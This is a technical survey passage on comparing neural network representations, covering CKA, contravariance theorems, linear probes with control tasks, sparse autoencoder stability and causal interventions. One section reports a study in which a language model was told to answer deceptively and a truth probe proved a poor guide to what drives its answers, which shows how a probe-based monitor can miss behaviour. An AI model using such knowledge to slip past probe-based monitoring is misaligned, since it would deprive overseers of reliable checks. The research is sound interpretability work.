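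Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then changed its hidden Gram matrix without affecting its output by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units with no outgoing connections. After each change, the network was more sensitive to noise in its weights. In another experiment, they made the hidden activations for 1,024 pictures form a drawing of two elephants, while the network classified every training picture as before. The researchers made these changes deliberately, so the results prove that networks with the same function can have a low similarity score, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

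### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

The contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble each other more. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, formalize this principle as theorems. They call layers from two networks weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's pre-nonlinearity values into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual units also match, up to rescaling.

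Their first theorem states that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit the task uses. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the next layer's values along the boundary where its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map can stretch or rotate those values but cannot remove the bend. If such a map relates the two networks after the nonlinearity, their bends must be in the same places, so each used unit must have a matching unit in the other network that switches on at the same boundary. If every solution to the task needs at least 80 used units in a layer of 100, at least 80% of the units will match.

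A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and have no redundant units, they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer, except for a set of weights with probability zero under a random draw. In support, Yamins and Nayebi cite networks similar to AlexNet, trained from different starting weights. Linear regression between these networks worked much better just before each nonlinearity than just after it, so the networks diverged at each nonlinearity and became more similar again before the next one.

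None of the smaller examples above contradicts these theorems. Linear networks have no bends. In the ring, the bends of opposite neurons cancel, so the output is a linear function of the stimulus and the task requires no nonlinear units. The two XOR networks only have to match on four inputs, which are too few to reveal where their bends are. With ReLU units, for example, the first network could compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the second ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are correct on the four binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. A task that specified the answer at that point would rule out at least one of them.

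The theory gives a reason to take low similarity seriously when two networks solve the same demanding task. Under its assumptions, networks with the same function have matching units, so units that don't match are evidence of a different function. It is uncertain whether trained networks satisfy these assumptions. Yamins and Nayebi argue that most units in a layer are probably necessary for broad tasks, but they leave this to be measured, for instance by removing units. They also leave open whether training tends to reach the exceptional weights.

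Real networks' outputs agree only approximately, and the theorem's guarantee weakens with each layer back from the output. If the error could double at every step, the term that limits the guarantee would grow about a million times over ten layers. In a transformer, the theorems predict matching units inside the feed-forward sublayers but not in the residual stream, the running sum of outputs that passes from block to block.

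Yamins and Nayebi prove that perfectly matching units do not guarantee high RSA or CKA. A network can contain several copies of a unit and divide the outgoing weight among them without changing its function. A network with nine copies of a unit for a and one unit for b has the same Gram matrix as network X, while a network with one unit for a and nine copies of a unit for b has the same Gram matrix as Z. These two networks contain the same distinct units, but their CKA is 0.22 and approaches zero as the number of copies grows.

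Yamins and Nayebi propose correcting this by counting each distinct unit only once, with its responses scaled to length one, before computing the Gram matrix. The corrected score for these two networks would be 1. Applying the correction to a real network would first require identifying the redundant units, and most brain recordings include only a fraction of the neurons. A recording that samples one type of neuron more heavily than another has the same effect on the Gram matrix as extra copies, so a low score between a model and a brain may partly depend on where the electrodes were.

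## Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A similarity score can be high when two representations don't share a particular feature and low when they do, so a claim about one feature needs a test of that feature. A linear probe tests whether the feature is readable from a layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide evidence that the feature has its own direction, and an intervention tests whether the network uses the feature. Each method can give false positives, so each needs its own controls.

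### Reading a feature with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the network and record the activations x at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant c that bring w · x + c as close as possible to the labels. The sign of w · x + c is the probe's prediction for a new input.

Suppose the label is feature b in the three small networks from the earlier sections. X has units 3a and b, Y has a single unit a, and Z has units a and 3b.

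| Network | CKA with X | Best linear estimate of b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Unit 2 | 100% |
| Y | 0.99 | 0 for every input | 50% |
| Z | 0.22 | Unit 2 divided by 3 | 100% |

The probe corrects both misleading CKA scores. On Y, it predicts b no better than chance, because b is 1 for half of the inputs at each value of a.

A feature's strength can still affect probe accuracy if the activations are noisy. If every unit also varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe would be right about 84% of the time on X and 99.9% on Z. Lower accuracy may therefore mean that a feature is weak, not that the network has learned it less completely.

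A probe's success on held-out inputs provides some evidence of a shared direction if those inputs are a combination of features missing from the training data, but not if they are random repeats of combinations already in it. For example, a probe trained on three of the four inputs to X still learns to use unit 2 alone, and it gives the right answer on the fourth. In a layer with a separate unit for each input, the probe would fail on the fourth, because that input's unit would be inactive throughout training and the probe could not learn its weight.

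A linear probe's failure is less informative than its success. For example, no linear rule on X can give the product ab for more than three of the four inputs, although the two units determine it completely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case where a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did. But a probe that multiplies a by b computes part of the result itself, so a probe's success is weaker evidence about the network when the probe can compute more.

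### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the representation it reads. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same in all contexts. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Because words recur, the researchers could still test the probe on new sentences.

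Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

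Comparing a trained network with an untrained one on the same labels shows what training added. A control task instead changes the labels and keeps the network, to check what the probe could have memorised. A feature can pass the control task even if training added nothing to it, as colour would in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks.

A high control score can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it reached 74.48% on a control task of this kind. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the study, which contradicted the study's other results. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels cannot already be encoded in the representation. The control labels depend only on the word, so a layer that identifies words clearly makes the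 labels easier to learn.

The random labels should also preserve any shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On average, their probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher by 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

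A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on the wrong property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe that relied on frequency could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and so score as selective. Detecting this requires test sentences in which frequency does not predict part of speech.

### Readable features that the network does not use

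A language model can give a wrong answer while the right one is still readable from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer, using only trials that the model answered wrongly. In one setting, the probe found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the best layer for a probe and the best layer for an intervention were different in vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. These networks divide the picture into patches and keep an activation vector for each. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count only weakly from the vectors of patches that contained objects, but changing those vectors affected the network's answer. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the same patches, but changing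 their vectors had no effect, probably because the network had already moved the count to the vector from which it produces its answer.

### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

From an activation vector h, an SAE's encoder computes a long list of strengths f that are zero or positive. The decoder then rebuilds h as

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant,

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

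‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second favours using few directions at a time. Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. Below, "SAE feature" means one dictionary entry, which may or may not match a property of the input.

To test for a particular feature, such as colour, we can look for the SAE feature whose activation best predicts the colour label, then check it on new inputs. If one SAE feature tracks colour across all shapes and backgrounds, colour probably has its own direction.

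Clustering can also find directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) clustered the activations of an early ResNet-50 layer and used each cluster's centre as a direction. By an automated measure, the pictures that most strongly activated one of these directions looked more alike than those that most strongly activated a single unit. The clusters also did slightly better than an SAE. But similar pictures can share several properties, so this measure does not show which one the direction follows.

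An SAE's sparsity penalty can produce misleading directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six directions, one for each colour and shape, and use two for each picture. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use one for each picture. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, with length one and strength 1, and the penalty is λ per unit of strength. The six-direction dictionary has a penalty of 2λ per picture. The nine-direction dictionary gives the same perfect reconstruction with a single strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, which has no entry for blue even though the network has a direction for it.

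Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so many were at least partly combinations. Smaller SAEs missed some information entirely, since adding certain features from a larger SAE improved their reconstructions. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

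### Whether separate SAEs find the same features

If SAE features belong to the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

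Two SAEs for the small language model Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear meanings, so a sensible description of an SAE feature does not show that another SAE would find it. SAEs that used the summed penalty instead of TopK were more consistent.

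This method works only within one layer, because directions from different networks lie in different spaces. Between networks, researchers compare how strongly features activate on the same inputs, as Longon and colleagues did for image classifiers. If features don't match, the cause may be a difference between the networks or between the SAEs. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same network shows how much mismatch to expect from the SAEs alone.

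More recent results suggest that much of the instability is in features that matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them for a fair comparison. This still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing the stable features did.

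Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Each SAE seems to have learned different axes for that subspace, similar to the effect of rotating a layer's units. If so, the activations contain the information, but there is no reason to single out any one direction in the subspace as a feature. On a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable except at the loosest matching thresholds, yet automatic descriptions could still score well. A feature's reappearance across SAEs is therefore better evidence that the network learned it than a plausible description is.

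In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) challenge the conclusion that no correct dictionary exists. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the combinations of directions and their strengths vary freely enough. They then prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer directions per input, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K directions for some inputs.

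The example of the nine coloured shapes is consistent with the theorem, because it gives all colours and shapes the same strength, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce them, and the SAE would need a separate direction for each. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how freely features vary in real data.

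Peng and colleagues also derive the prediction that a dictionary that is too small should learn the most common features and keep them as it grows. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%. These results conflict with Paulo and Belrose's less than the figures suggest, because Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller SAEs share more features and that the most frequently active features tend to reappear. In addition, about 30% of the directions in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature SAE lacked a match in at least one larger SAE.

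The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. When one type of SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did, but only 2% of its features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

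Good reconstruction does not show that the features are correct either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. On real language models, SAEs with some parts frozen at or near random values did about as well as fully trained ones at interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and at editing the model's knowledge (0.73 vs. 0.72).

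Failing to find an SAE feature for shape is weak evidence that a layer has no direction for shape, especially if shape rarely varies in the training data. Finding one is much stronger evidence if the feature reappears when training starts from different weights and has no counterpart in an untrained network.

### Changing the activations

An intervention changes a layer's activations and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Researchers can add a multiple of a direction, replace the value along it with the value from another input, or remove it. To remove a set of SAE features, they subtract those features' contributions:

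h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ.

To show that the network uses a feature, an intervention on it must change the output that should depend on the feature and leave the other outputs the same. Lampinen and colleagues' easy and hard features met both conditions. Changing random directions by a similar amount is a control, since any large enough disturbance can alter an output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an intervention to find out what a truth probe measures. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE both by the alignment of each feature's direction with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in the feature. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common.

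They removed the shared features, an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe, and an equal number of random ones:

| SAE features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Shared by the two rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than removing the shared features did, but it changed fewer of the model's answers. A monitor that relied on the probe could therefore register a large change while the model's behaviour stayed almost the same.

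The comparison is biased towards the shared features, because the researchers had selected them partly for their effect on the answer. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with figures of 12.2% and 8.5%. The probe's ranking also ignored how active each feature was, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Removing features selected with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers.

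In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and the answers did not become more accurate. The features affect the output, but this experiment cannot show whether they represent the truth of a statement or a general tendency to answer "True".

### Interventions outside the normal range

An intervention can produce activations that no real input would produce, and the network may respond to them in ways it never otherwise would. Suppose the step after network X computes

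unit 1 − 10 × ReLU(unit 2 − 2).

Unit 2 carries b, so it is always 1 or −1. At both values the second term is zero and the output is 3a, so changing unit 2 from 1 to −1 has no effect. If a researcher raises unit 2 to 5, a value it never takes, the output for an input with a = 1 falls from 3 to −27, which would make it seem that the network uses b.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common intervention methods push activations outside their natural distribution. Some published experiments multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15. The paper also constructs examples where an intervention produces the expected behaviour through a normally inactive pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes such "pernicious" cases from harmless ones, where the unusual part of the activations lies in directions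 that don't affect later layers. In a real network, no one knows beforehand which successful interventions work through the usual pathways.

Using values from real inputs helps, but it does not solve the problem if no real input produces the new combination of values. Small changes are also safer than large ones. In the truth experiment, removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the length of the activation vector on average. But even a small change might do harm by activating a unit that is normally off.

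A network may still use a feature even if an intervention to remove it changes no answers. Suppose a layer has two units that both equal b, and the next step outputs "yes" if their sum is positive. Setting one unit to zero changes no answers, although the network depends entirely on b. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the removal would show that b can still be read from the other unit. Researchers would need to remove both copies before concluding that the network did not use b.

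### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without following the usual approach of explaining each mechanism and comparing the explanations. They identify the parts of each network that do not contribute to its behaviour on a task, then alter those parts to create variants that should work in the same way as the original. If the two networks share a mechanism, a variant of network 1 should be no closer to other variants of network 1 than to variants of network 2.

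They measure closeness by how well a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's. Let p₁ be the share of comparisons in which a variant of network 1 is at least as close to another variant of network 1 as to one of network 2, and let p₂ be the same for network 2. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

The measure is 1 if both shares are one half, and 0 if variants are always closer to their own kind. It improves on a single similarity score because the variants show how much two networks with the same mechanism can differ.

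Sun and Toneva checked the method on transformers with known mechanisms. The transformers had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. Four hand-written programs sorted the list, and two used counting. Each program had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it distinguished networks that solved the same task by different methods.

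They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier findings, but models in the same family also share training data and design, which could also raise their congruity.

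Another weakness of the formula is that the score is also 1 if p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, which could happen if the variants of network 1 were nearly identical and those of network 2 were widely scattered around them. Reporting the two shares separately would reveal this. A high congruity would not identify any feature the networks share, so a claim about colour or shape would still need a probe and an intervention.

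### Using Gram matrices to choose the tests

Probing every layer for every possible feature is impractical, but Gram matrices can narrow the search. A map of the CKA between all pairs of layers shows where the activations change most, and researchers can place probes on both sides of these boundaries. Kornblith and colleagues similarly used linear classifiers to check their 66-layer network. A few dominant inputs can create false boundaries, so it is worth recomputing the map without them before placing probes. Interventions should cover more than the layer where the probe does best, given what happened in the networks that count objects.

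An image of a single Gram matrix can also suggest which feature to test, as the helix stripes did in the protein images.

To compare two networks, we can predict one network's units from the other's and compute a Gram matrix of what remains. Linear regression of X's units on Y's removes 3a and leaves only b. The Gram matrix of the remainder is 1 for every pair of inputs with the same b and −1 for every other pair. It therefore sorts the inputs into two groups, which someone could examine to work out what b is. The same calculation for X and Z leaves nothing, although their CKA is 0.22.

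In a real layer, the remainder would contain many features and some noise. The inputs with the most positive and most negative entries in its leading eigenvector would suggest a first candidate feature. A probe on new inputs could test whether that feature is readable from one network and not the other. To find out whether the first network uses the feature, researchers could swap its value between real inputs while keeping the other features fixed.
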